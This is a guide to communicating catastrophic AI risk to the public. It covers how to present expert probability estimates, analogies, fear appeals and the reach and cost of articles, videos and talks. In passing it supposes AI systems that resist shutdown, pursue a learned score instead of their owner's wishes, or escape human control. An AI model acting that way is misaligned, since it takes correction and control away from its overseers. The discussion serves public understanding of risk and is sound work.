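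Across the four online experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a verbal warning of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. On the BBC website, a range did not measurably reduce trust in the number or its producers. Adding the word "estimated" didn't make people see a figure as more uncertain, so writing "an estimated 5%" does little to convey uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* advises against replacing a range with a general statement that there is some uncertainty.

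These experiments give some support for using ranges, but they tested statistics about the present, with ranges based on data. A range for AI risk usually comes from people's opinions and can run from nearly 0% to 99%. Readers may react very differently to a range that wide. The writer should also explain where the range comes from, because readers may otherwise mistake it for a margin of error.

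### What experts' numbers refer to

Experts often give different estimates because they are answering different questions. The estimates below come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

| Source of the estimate | Probability | Outcome | Period or condition |
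|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | No period given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI turns out to be catastrophic | No period given |
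| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation | No period given |
| 38% of AI researchers in a 2023 survey | At least 10% | Extremely bad, such as human extinction | If AI comes to outperform humans at every task |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless. Williams' 70% is conditional on governments and companies doing nothing to slow AI development, so someone who expects a slowdown could accept his reasoning and still give a much lower figure. The individuals in the table are also people whose estimates became news, and the table leaves out those who think the risk is close to zero.

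*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, is the usual source for the claim that experts put the risk at 5%. A campaigner could report that 38% of the researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster, and a sceptic could use the same answers to report that 62% see less than a 10% chance, so an explainer should include both figures.

Probability estimates are much higher for less extreme outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 70%. "Experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not" would be a fair headline, but many readers would assume it was about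 extinction.

A plain statement of the evidence might be:

> Experts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey, 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The other 62% gave a lower figure. These are personal judgements, and nobody has a record of predicting events like this.

### When the reader's own guess is higher than 5%

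As the AI Impacts polls suggested, hearing "5%" can lower the estimates of people who started higher. It can also raise the estimates of people who started lower. If readers move halfway from their own estimate to the one they are told, someone who starts at 1% goes up to 3%, while someone who starts at 20% goes down to 12.5%. In an audience divided equally between the two, the average falls from 10.5% to 7.75%, although half the audience has become more worried.

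Writers should still give the number, and can explain why 5% might be a lot. For example, few people would board a plane with a 1-in-20 chance of crashing. The comparison is imperfect because the risk of a plane crash can be estimated from past flights, but there are no records of advanced AI to use in the same way.

### Analogies and science fiction

An analogy makes one feature of a danger easier to grasp, but it may also suggest features the danger doesn't have. Writers can look for these before publishing by asking a test reader what else the comparison implies.

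| Comparison | What it makes easier to grasp | False belief it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and other animals | A more capable group can harm a weaker one without hating it | AI has evolved instincts to compete and reproduce |
| Nuclear weapons | Rivals can race to build something that endangers them all | AI is harmless until a person decides to use it |
| A plane with a 5% chance of crashing | A small probability can be unacceptable | Someone has measured the probability |
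| A genie that takes wishes literally | An instruction can leave out things people care about | The danger comes from AI misunderstanding ordinary language |
| A killer robot in a film | AI could act against people | The danger requires hatred, consciousness or a metal body |

Comparing AI to a genie that takes wishes too literally is less convincing now, because current chatbots usually understand what people mean. Readers who use them may dismiss the whole argument. A writer could instead describe a system that understands what its owner wants but has learned to pursue something else, such as a high score.

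Whether such comparisons change people's beliefs is less certain. *From tools to thieves* (2025) cites decades of psychological research in which metaphors for subjects such as crime and illness changed people's behaviour. Its own study collected the metaphors people use for AI. These can reveal people's attitudes, but they can't show that hearing a metaphor changes those attitudes.

Hou and colleagues tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers. Between January and May 2026, they randomly assigned Americans to read seven or eight pages of articles about AI. Some read, for example, that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. A separate group read articles about severe dangers. The researchers removed people who failed a comprehension test, which left 815.

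The human-like wording made little or no difference to views on who is responsible for harm, whether AI will replace workers or whether humans could lose control. This is good evidence that changing "wants" to "is trained to" won't make an explainer much less alarming. However, the researchers tested only one reading session and didn't ask whether readers thought AI has feelings, the mistake that the misleading version of the shutdown argument encourages. Accuracy is still a good reason to avoid "wants to live".

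Readers already have a picture of AI from science fiction, and a writer can't ignore it. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars, who thought the dominant stories about AI present it as either a threat or a miracle and distract people from what the technology can do. The researchers didn't measure the public's beliefs, so this is informed opinion. A writer can mention the resemblance to a film once, then state how the argument differs. In the shutdown example, "It would not need to fear death or hate the owner" states the difference without naming a film.

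### Common failures

Undefined terms are a problem even for experts. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Familiar phrases can be unclear too. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers' median forecasts differed by more than 69 years depending on whether they were asked about AI that could do most human jobs or about the full automation of labour. Readers therefore learn very little from a date for "human-level AI" unless the writer defines the term.

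Replacing jargon is worthwhile, but it doesn't always help people understand. *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding* (2025) found that new wordings improved understanding of some climate terms but not others, and didn't make people more willing to act. So the layperson checking a draft should explain each important term separately.

Skipped steps in an explanation are harder to notice because readers may be persuaded anyway. One of the alarming articles in the experiment by Hou and colleagues went straight from rapid progress to the claim that AI may soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". After reading that set of articles, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, but their views on loss of control did not clearly change. A writer who looked only at the first two results might think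 the articles had explained the danger well.

False precision often comes from calculation. If a writer multiplies four guesses of 70%, 60%, 50% and 30%, the result is 6.3%, but the decimal adds no information, because raising only the last guess to 50% gives 10.5%. It is more honest to write "roughly 5% to 10%, depending mostly on the last step", which also shows readers which step to examine.

Claims about what AI can do go out of date fastest. In a 2022 survey, researchers' median forecast for AI that could do most human jobs was 2060, and a year later it was 2047. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made the sentence "AI agents have caused trouble only inside tests" false, though it might have seemed safe a month earlier. Writers should give the date and the name of the system for every such claim, and check it again before each new edition. The shutdown argument will last longer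 than any example of it, so it helps to put the example in a separate paragraph that can be replaced when necessary.

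## Fear, hope and what people are asked to do

An explainer about catastrophic AI risk can frighten people even if its writer only wants to inform them. Some frightened readers will look for something to do, while others will stop reading or decide the writer is exaggerating. Psychologists have studied these reactions since the 1950s, mostly with messages about health. The main account of them comes from communication researcher Kim Witte.

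### Witte's model

*Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (Witte, 1992) set out the extended parallel process model, partly to explain why some frightening messages fail. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applies the model to environmental and technological dangers. According to the model, people make two judgements, one after the other.

People first judge how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer. In 1988 the US authorities urged most households to test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded because they didn't think their own homes were dangerous.

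People who do feel threatened then judge whether they can respond effectively. Witte distinguishes confidence that one can take an action (self-efficacy) from confidence that the action would work (response efficacy). For example, almost anyone can sign an online petition, but many people doubt that signing achieves anything.

If efficacy seems high enough, people try to control the danger. Otherwise they try to control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or resenting the message as manipulation (which Witte calls reactance).

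| Threat | Efficacy | Predicted response | Example after reading about loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Not considered | None | A reader thinks AI is a problem for programmers and moves on |
| High | High | Controls the danger | A reader writes to a senator about a bill on safety tests |
| High | Low | Denial | A reader decides that it's all hype |
| High | Low | Avoidance | A reader closes the page and skips later news about AI |
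| High | Low | Reactance | A reader complains that the writer is scaring people to raise money |

Witte calls the point where perceived threat exceeds perceived efficacy the critical point. Suppose a woman rates the threat from AI at 4 out of 10 and her ability to help reduce it at 6. A message that raises her threat rating to 8 takes her past the critical point unless it also gives her something to do that raises her efficacy rating to at least 8. The scales are invented for this example. Threat and efficacy have no obvious common unit, which makes the model hard to refute, because a researcher can explain any failed message by concluding that efficacy was too low.

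When a message doesn't show people that they can do something effective about a threat, they rely on what they already believe, which for AI is often discouraging. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in Seismic's research saw technological change as something that happens to them. In the same research, 42% thought AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they do.

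Witte lists nuclear accidents and DNA technology among the dangers that people find very threatening and feel powerless against. Catastrophic AI risk probably belongs with them. She also cites a poll of people living near two French nuclear power stations, taken after European governments had responded to Chernobyl by insisting that their own reactors were safe. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radioactivity. These people already knew that reactors could be dangerous, whereas many readers of an AI explainer won't know that about AI. Even so, an explainer that devotes ten paragraphs to the danger and one sentence to possible remedies may leave out what frightened readers most want to know.

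### What experiments on fear appeals have found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, covering 27,372 people in total. Each study compared a frightening message with a less frightening one or no message. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the frightening message would be further in that direction than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time.

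Frightening messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, and also when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, rather than a habit such as exercise. Messages without efficacy statements had weaker effects but did not backfire on average. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Witte's model, in which frightening people without offering a remedy makes them reject the advice. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples included enough levels of fear to test this.

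Individual experiments vary a lot around these averages. In a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella, frightening content had no effect on intentions when the message offered little efficacy (−0.01) and a large effect when it offered more (0.81). In a 2009 experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues, the effect was about the same with an efficacy message (0.52) as without one (0.59), though each figure comes from fewer than fifty people.

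Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, still advised against using fear alone. According to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she thought teaching people the skills they need would work better in most situations. She also pointed out that the studies compared more and less frightening messages rather than frightened and calm people. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear.

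Some researchers reject the positive conclusion. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which opponents of fear appeals argue that frightening messages provoke defensive reactions and rarely work. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that a 2013 meta-analysis found negative effects.

Evidence on what people do afterwards is scarcer. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and in it, adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many had a tetanus vaccine. That is limited evidence, but the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues also found a large gap between intention and action.

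### Why health is a poor guide to AI

A reader of an explainer cannot prevent a loss of control over AI alone, whereas a tetanus vaccine protects anyone who gets it, whatever other people do. To think that writing to a politician would help, the reader has to believe that enough other people will write, that the government will respond and that the resulting rule will work. If they give each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, the chance of all three is 12.5%. They may then wonder whether their own letter would make any difference.

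A 1965 experiment by Powell, included in the meta-analysis, compared threats to the listener, the listener's family and the nation. The effects were −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01 respectively. This hints that the target of a threat matters, but each figure comes from fewer than thirty people, so the pattern could easily be chance.

Witte's model is also hard to apply to collective action. She gives angry protest by a nuclear reactor's neighbours as an example of reactance, in which people manage their fear instead of the danger. But if the danger depends on what a government or company does, protest may be one of the few ways to reduce it. Researchers who apply the model to AI would have to decide beforehand which kinds of protest count as controlling the danger. Otherwise they could interpret the same march as a success or a failure.

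### Terror management theory and extinction

According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, which people reduce by defending their self-esteem and the beliefs of their culture. Trippenbach and colleagues use this theory to argue against extinction messages. They expect a line such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to attract attention at first but then trigger these defences, leading most people to dismiss it.

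One objection is that warnings of extinction did move many people who now work on AI safety. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that these people are probably unusual in being able to think about death and still act. They may be right, but they have no evidence comparing these people with others.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory, using the 89 samples in which the message explicitly mentioned death. The theory predicts that mentioning death helps when a message recommends something that raises self-esteem, such as dieting, and does harm when it asks people to give up a source of self-esteem, such as tanning. It also predicts that mentioning death works better after a delay, once people's first urge to argue with the message has passed. The results supported none of these predictions. But they come mostly from warnings about a person's own health, and people may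 react differently to the idea that everyone will die.

The theory's basic experiments are also in doubt. Many Labs 4, a multi-laboratory psychology project, failed to replicate a classic result in which thinking about death made Americans favour someone who praised their country over someone who criticised it. Supporters of the theory disputed the project's data analysis.

In Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, reading about existential risk from AI made people believe in it more, not less, which is indirect evidence against a strong version of the argument. The experiments measured beliefs just after reading, so they don't show whether people later avoided the subject. The low MaxDiff ranking of extinction messages fits the theory, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as vague wording.

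### Gloom, sharing and effort

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI risk than vaccination is, because no individual can stop it. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change.

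The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a climate fact on social media. They also measured effort by giving people the dull task of searching pages of numbers for particular combinations. Each completed page paid for a real tree, up to eight trees.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, with a 94% chance that the true effect was between 9.8% and 14.6%. The largest effects of any intervention on belief and policy support were only 2.3% and 2.6%. Yet people who saw the gloomy message completed fewer pages of the tree task, so the best choice of message depends on whether a campaign wants people to share it or to plant trees.

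Gloom may not be the main reason for the fall in effort. None of the eleven interventions increased tree planting, and several others reduced it, including one in which people wrote a letter to a child about what they were doing for the climate. The interventions that reduced planting were the longest, so people may have had less time left for the task. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained. They suggest that vivid consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile, as Witte's model would predict. The experiment can't separate this from tiredness.

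The policy results are more worrying for people writing about AI, because the gloomy message reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. They were a minority, since the average belief was about 86 out of 100, but an explainer about AI extinction will probably have many more doubters in its audience. The researchers estimated people's earlier beliefs instead of measuring them, so this result is less certain than the main ones.

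Fear can also go with a stronger intention to act. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) tested 17 exercises against a control group among 7,624 Americans who accepted that climate change was happening. Intentions to act rose most among people who imagined themselves living in a bad future that action could have prevented. The exercise also made them more afraid and angrier.

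Imagining a good future brought about by climate action did not clearly raise intentions, so replacing fear with hope isn't a reliable solution. Writing a letter for a child to read in 2050 was the second most effective exercise, and it increased hope and determination but also anger. Planning a collective action, such as donating or contacting a representative, also helped, but less.

In the same experiment, telling people how much various actions reduce emissions made those actions seem more effective, but it didn't make people more likely to intend to take them. The bad-future exercise strengthened intentions without making the actions seem more effective. Merely adding an efficacy statement to an AI explainer, such as a claim that a law would help, may therefore have little effect on what readers plan to do. Sinclair and colleagues measured intentions, however, and people may not have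 acted on them.

Moving people emotionally isn't enough either. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from the future, which for some was written as if from their own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on policy support or donations compared with the report. Writing a letter may do more than reading one, since the writer has to think about their own actions, but the experiment didn't test this.

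### Action and distress after warnings about AI

Studies of AI warnings have mostly measured beliefs, so they provide little evidence about anxiety, fatalism or political action. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, willingness to sign the petition fell after the optimistic and balanced statements but not after the pessimistic one, so the petition results aren't evidence that alarm makes people passive.

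The Harvard event illustrates what remains unknown. Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of existential risk rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. In Witte's terms, much of the audience left perceiving a very high threat, and what they did next should depend on whether they thought anyone could reduce it. The survey question was about the risk if companies proceed largely unimpeded, which at least implies that someone could impede them. But the survey was anonymous and ended with the event, so we can't use it to learn who later wrote to a politician or lost sleep from worry.

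Distress matters even when it doesn't change anyone's behaviour. A viewer who sleeps badly for a week after watching a video has been harmed, and people who are already anxious may be harmed more. This is a reason to leave out frightening details that explain nothing, such as a long description of people dying when the argument is about why a system might resist shutdown. It isn't a reason to hide a serious risk, since accurate news can be upsetting.

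Communicators should be especially careful with claims that a catastrophe is inevitable. Witte gives "It's too late" as an example of what people think when they turn from managing the danger to managing their fear. Such claims also misrepresent expert opinion, which is divided.

### Choosing what to ask for

A communicator can apply Witte's two kinds of efficacy to any request by asking whether readers will know how to do it and whether they will believe it could help. The answers below are judgements, not experimental results.

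| Request | How concrete it is | How believable it is that it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Learn more | Vague, unless it names something to read next | Low, because reading doesn't reduce the danger by itself |
| Support AI safety | Very vague | Low, because readers can't tell what would change |
| Support a named rule | Fairly concrete, if the text explains what companies would have to do | Moderate, if the text explains how the rule would reduce the danger |
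| Sign a petition for that rule | Very concrete and easy | Low to moderate, because many readers have seen petitions fail |
| Contact a representative about that rule | Concrete, if the text gives a name, a date and a sentence to send | Highest when a decision is close and the representative is undecided |

Readers told to "demand safe AI" have to work out whom to ask and for what. A better request might be "Before the committee votes on 12 March, ask your state senator to support outside safety tests for the most powerful AI models." Readers then have a single action to take, which the meta-analysis gives some reason to prefer, and know who will decide and when. In the climate experiment, people planning an action also thought about what might get in the way. Communicators could similarly ask readers to choose a time to write and to find the senator's address beforehand.

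The request also has to fit the danger. Someone who has just read that AI could kill everyone may find a rule about children's chatbots absurdly small. A global treaty would fit the danger better but may seem beyond the reader's influence. Outside testing is easier to connect to both the danger and what the reader can influence, provided the writer explains each step. For example, testers might find that a model resists shutdown, and a regulator could then delay its release. The writer should add that tests can miss problems, so that readers aren't misled into expecting complete protection.

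There is some evidence that public pressure can work. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research crediting nearly 300 interest groups with a measurable effect on American policy since 1945. This may encourage readers who think nobody listens, but a count of successes doesn't show how often campaigns fail. Writers can fairly tell readers that campaigns have sometimes changed the law, but not that their letter will make the difference.

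A writer can explain the risk without campaigning and still give readers something to do. The writer could describe two or three proposed rules, with the best argument for and against each, and then tell readers how to contact their representative, whichever side they take. For readers who are still unsure, the writer could suggest a specific article by someone who disagrees with the explainer.

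## Choosing a format: article, video, live talk or film

The same argument can take three minutes to read, half an hour to watch or an evening to hear at a public lecture. The format affects how many people the argument reaches, how long they stay with it, how much it costs to reach them and perhaps how much they change their minds. Researchers have measured changes of mind mainly for written texts, news videos and one talk, often in small samples. For the online videos that reach millions, there are good figures on views and cost but almost none on their effect on viewers.

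### News articles and videos

Alexia Georgiadis made an early comparison of news articles and videos for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about such risks. In December 2022 she recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific for ten surveys of 50 people each. In each survey, participants read one news article or watched one video about existential risk from AI, and answered the same questions before and after. The results came out in March 2023 in *Paper Summary*.

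For the first measure, participants ranked events that could cause human extinction in the next century. Georgiadis counted awareness as raised if a participant ranked AI higher afterwards or named it for the first time. Between 26% and 64% of participants met this test, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. The second measure was the participant's estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century, which rose from 13.5% to 20.3% on average. Videos did better than articles by an average of 4.8 points.

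The first measure exaggerates the effect because it counts only increases in awareness and treats anyone who dropped AI from the list as unaffected. If 30% of people changed their answers at random, half in each direction, the measure would show raised awareness in 15% even if the article had done nothing. People could also name AI as a threat minutes after reading about it just because they remembered the article. Georgiadis had no control group and didn't check how long the changes lasted.

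Video's lead may not be due to the format, since the speakers and arguments differed too. One reader of the summary attributed a CNN video's success to Stephen Hawking's reputation, while another credited the smooth delivery of James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who also appears in it. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would have to present the same script as a video and as text.

Existential Risk Observatory's April 2023 follow-up, *AI X Risk in the News*, tested seven new items on 350 Americans, again with 50 per item.

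| Item | Participants whose awareness rose | Rise in estimated chance of extinction | Rise in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | Between 30% and 48% | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |
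| Fox News article | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time, compared with 55% for the Fox News article and 62% for the Fox News video. But the video raised estimates of extinction about as much as The Economist did. With 50 people per item, The Economist's lead over CNN on the first measure is two people, and the gap between CNN and Fox News is only about nine. Longer articles also tended to do better, so the effects of trust and length may be hard to separate. The study also tested an article by Barten, the Observatory's founder. That article had one of the two smallest effects on estimates of extinction, so there is no sign that the connection helped it.

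The participants' answers before they saw anything may be the more useful result. In December 2022, 6.9% named AI among three possible causes of extinction, and four months later 12.3% did. The first round included Dutch participants, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but awareness was probably rising quickly after ChatGPT's release. Georgiadis was therefore testing people who had barely encountered the idea, unlike most audiences in 2026.

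Later experiments support the direction of these results more than their size. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised belief in a catastrophe compared with a control group. In AI Impacts' polls, short written arguments raised estimates by 1.3 points on average, about a fifth of the rise Georgiadis found. The arguments were much shorter than a news article, and by 2024 more people had already heard them. Hou and colleagues included alarming articles to check that one reading session could shift opinions, and the articles shifted some opinions but not others. None of these studies compared an article with a video, so the advantage Georgiadis found for video still needs a proper test.

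### Three minutes of text

In *Effective AI Outreach*, a much cheaper study, Wilson reports a more dramatic figure, with 79% of participants becoming more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with a short text. He gave each of 100 people one of four texts: a summary of expert opinion, an explanation of how AI systems can take their goals too literally, an analogy about an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a company, or a story about gradual loss of control. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family, and he recruited the other 80 through Prolific for a total of $125.71.

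Wilson asked people after they read the text whether it had affected their concern. He hadn't asked how concerned they were beforehand, so the 79% is not a measured change. People had to remember how worried they had been a few minutes earlier, and they could easily guess which answer he hoped for, especially if they knew him.

The answer options made this worse, because three of the five were degrees of "more concerned" and the others were "less concerned" and "no change". People clicking at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time. The results should be compared with the share who would have reported more concern after reading an irrelevant text, such as AI Impacts' argument about music, but Wilson did not include one.

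People's reported concern can also differ from the change in their probability estimates. In Wilson's pilot, 80% of those who read about expert opinion said they were more concerned, although they had read that most researchers surveyed gave "at least a 5% chance" of a catastrophic outcome. When AI Impacts asked for a probability before and after each argument, the one from expert opinion did worst. The two texts weren't identical, but a person can sincerely report more concern about a danger while giving it a lower probability.

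The story about gradual loss of control scored highest, with an average of 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, and the text about literal goals scored lowest, at 1.24. Differences this large could easily arise by chance among groups of 25 (p = 0.18). The effect size Wilson cites (Cohen's f = 0.23) measures how much the four texts differed from one another in this analysis, so it doesn't support his claim that reading had a moderate effect on concern. The pilot is a reasonable way to pick candidates for a larger trial, and the story would be one of them.

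### A public talk

Live events reach few people but hold their attention for much longer. They also let a speaker respond to the audience's doubts, which a writer has to guess. The Harvard event on 11 March 2026 lasted about an hour. After Soares' short talk, Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

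The average rise of about 6 points in stated probability came from a minority of the audience. Kestin and Soares report that 29 of the 89 people who completed both surveys raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The changes depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
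| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had given similar estimates beforehand, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why newcomers moved further. An argument probably has most effect the first time someone hears it. This is a problem for anyone planning talks, because people who already know the subject are the most likely to come. Nearly half of this sample had heard a great deal about it or called themselves experts.

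Part of the pattern may come from the survey itself, which asked about earlier exposure only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might decide in hindsight that they had known only "a little", and would also be likely to have raised their estimate.

Self-selection also limits the results, because these people chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median estimate was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. In this audience, 93% agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. A talk that shifts the views of people like these may have much less effect on students who are required to attend.

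Not everyone in the room answered both surveys, which introduced a second round of selection. Of about 180 people, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and 40 answered only the first. Some of those 40 may have left because the talk didn't convince them. If none of the 40 changed their estimates, the average rise across everyone who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

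The survey also had no control group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the results. The study is good evidence that an hour's discussion can coincide with a noticeable change among interested newcomers. Georgiadis found a rise of nearly the same size, but the two studies began with such different people that comparing them can't show whether a talk works better than an article.

### Online video

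The largest audiences are online. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, released two long videos about AI risk on its channel AI in Context. One retells the *AI 2027* scenario, and the other is about the episode in which Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".

| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
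| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.42 |

80,000 Hours puts the second video's cost at $0.39 per hour of viewing, but dividing its own totals gives $0.42. In a 2026 update, it reported that the first video had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million. Views lasted about nine minutes on average, and some people will have watched more than once.

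The same team made both videos on similar budgets, yet one drew more than three times as many views. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to a strong story, cinematic images, a likeable presenter and repeated testing of titles and thumbnails, though these are guesses based on only two videos. An organisation that can afford only one video will probably find it very hard to predict how many people will watch it.

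A popular video may also explain less. One critic complained that the *AI 2027* video didn't make an argument, and 80,000 Hours later felt that its first two videos had approached its central message only indirectly. Its third video adapts Yudkowsky and Soares' book and sets out a full case for loss of control. One viewer worried that it might be too technical for a general audience, and another found it unclear why the AI in the story was causing extinction. Testing a draft on a few lay viewers would probably have revealed both problems.

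80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on who is watching and whether the videos change what anyone does. It estimates that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour reading its website. That hundredfold range matters far more than the roughly fourfold difference between 11 and 42 cents.

Even a very successful video is a small part of what people see about AI. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* analysed about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, with more than two billion views. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that opposed it by about three to one. Existential risk made up 8% of the opposing content, weighted by views, behind creative theft (22%), deepfakes and misinformation (19%) and job losses (13%). If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, about 2% of views went to videos about existential risk. The researchers found the videos by keyword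 and used language models to sort them, so the percentages are approximate.

Many of the most popular videos on existential risk showed well-known figures such as Geoffrey Hinton giving their views. Viewers learn that a famous scientist is worried, but may not learn why.

### What a dollar of attention buys

In September 2025, Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels on a single scale. Their measure starts with the minutes people spend watching and then adjusts for quality:

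quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the value of the audience compared with a random person in the world. Qf is how well the video gets its message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for about ten years. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how much the rater agrees with the message. Dividing the result by the cost gives a figure per dollar.

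One example is *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, which had about 507,000 views at the time. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people spent about 4.56 million minutes watching (507,000 × 27 × 1/3). Using the $20,000 prize the film had won as a rough stand-in for its cost gives 228 minutes per dollar. A rater who chose 4, 0.5 and 1 for the three quality factors would double this to 456, while one who chose 2, 0.5 and 0.5 would halve it to 114. Both sets of ratings are invented but reasonable, and the results differ by a factor of four.

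Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels delivered about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 after an adjustment for its mostly American audience, and paying to promote a video on YouTube would also buy about 8. The gap between the channels and YouTube promotion is smaller than it looks, because Abramovitch multiplied every channel's minutes by at least 2 for audience quality but left the promotion figure unadjusted. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* promotes its programme with a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen also have a stake in the answer, since Chen's organisation, Manifund, funds such videos.

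Newspaper articles may be just as cheap. The Observatory's founder replied to the estimate by putting the articles it had placed at 254 minutes per dollar, before any adjustment for quality. He relied mostly on circulation figures, which he conceded might be too high because many people who receive a newspaper never read a given article.

Several creators disputed their cost-effectiveness scores. Miles pointed out that the estimate put his costs at $1 million, when he had received about $300,000 in grants, and that it left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. He calculated that the two mistakes together made him look at least twelve times less cost-effective than he was. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of unpaid work. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips on TikTok, thought his score should be 389 instead of 18. Abramovitch accepted some corrections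 but still counted unpaid time, because creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves.

Other critics objected to counting minutes at all. Jeff Kaufman said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, although the formula scores the long video higher, at 240 million minutes to 200 million. Michael Dickens suspected that a viewer's first minute is worth far more than their hundredth. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, six times as many as the next channel. Abramovitch answered that people rarely act because of a one-minute video. Both views could be right, because the two kinds of video may do different jobs. The Harvard results suggest that people's beliefs change most when a subject is new to them, which favours brief introductions, but persuading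 someone to change career or write to a politician may take hours.

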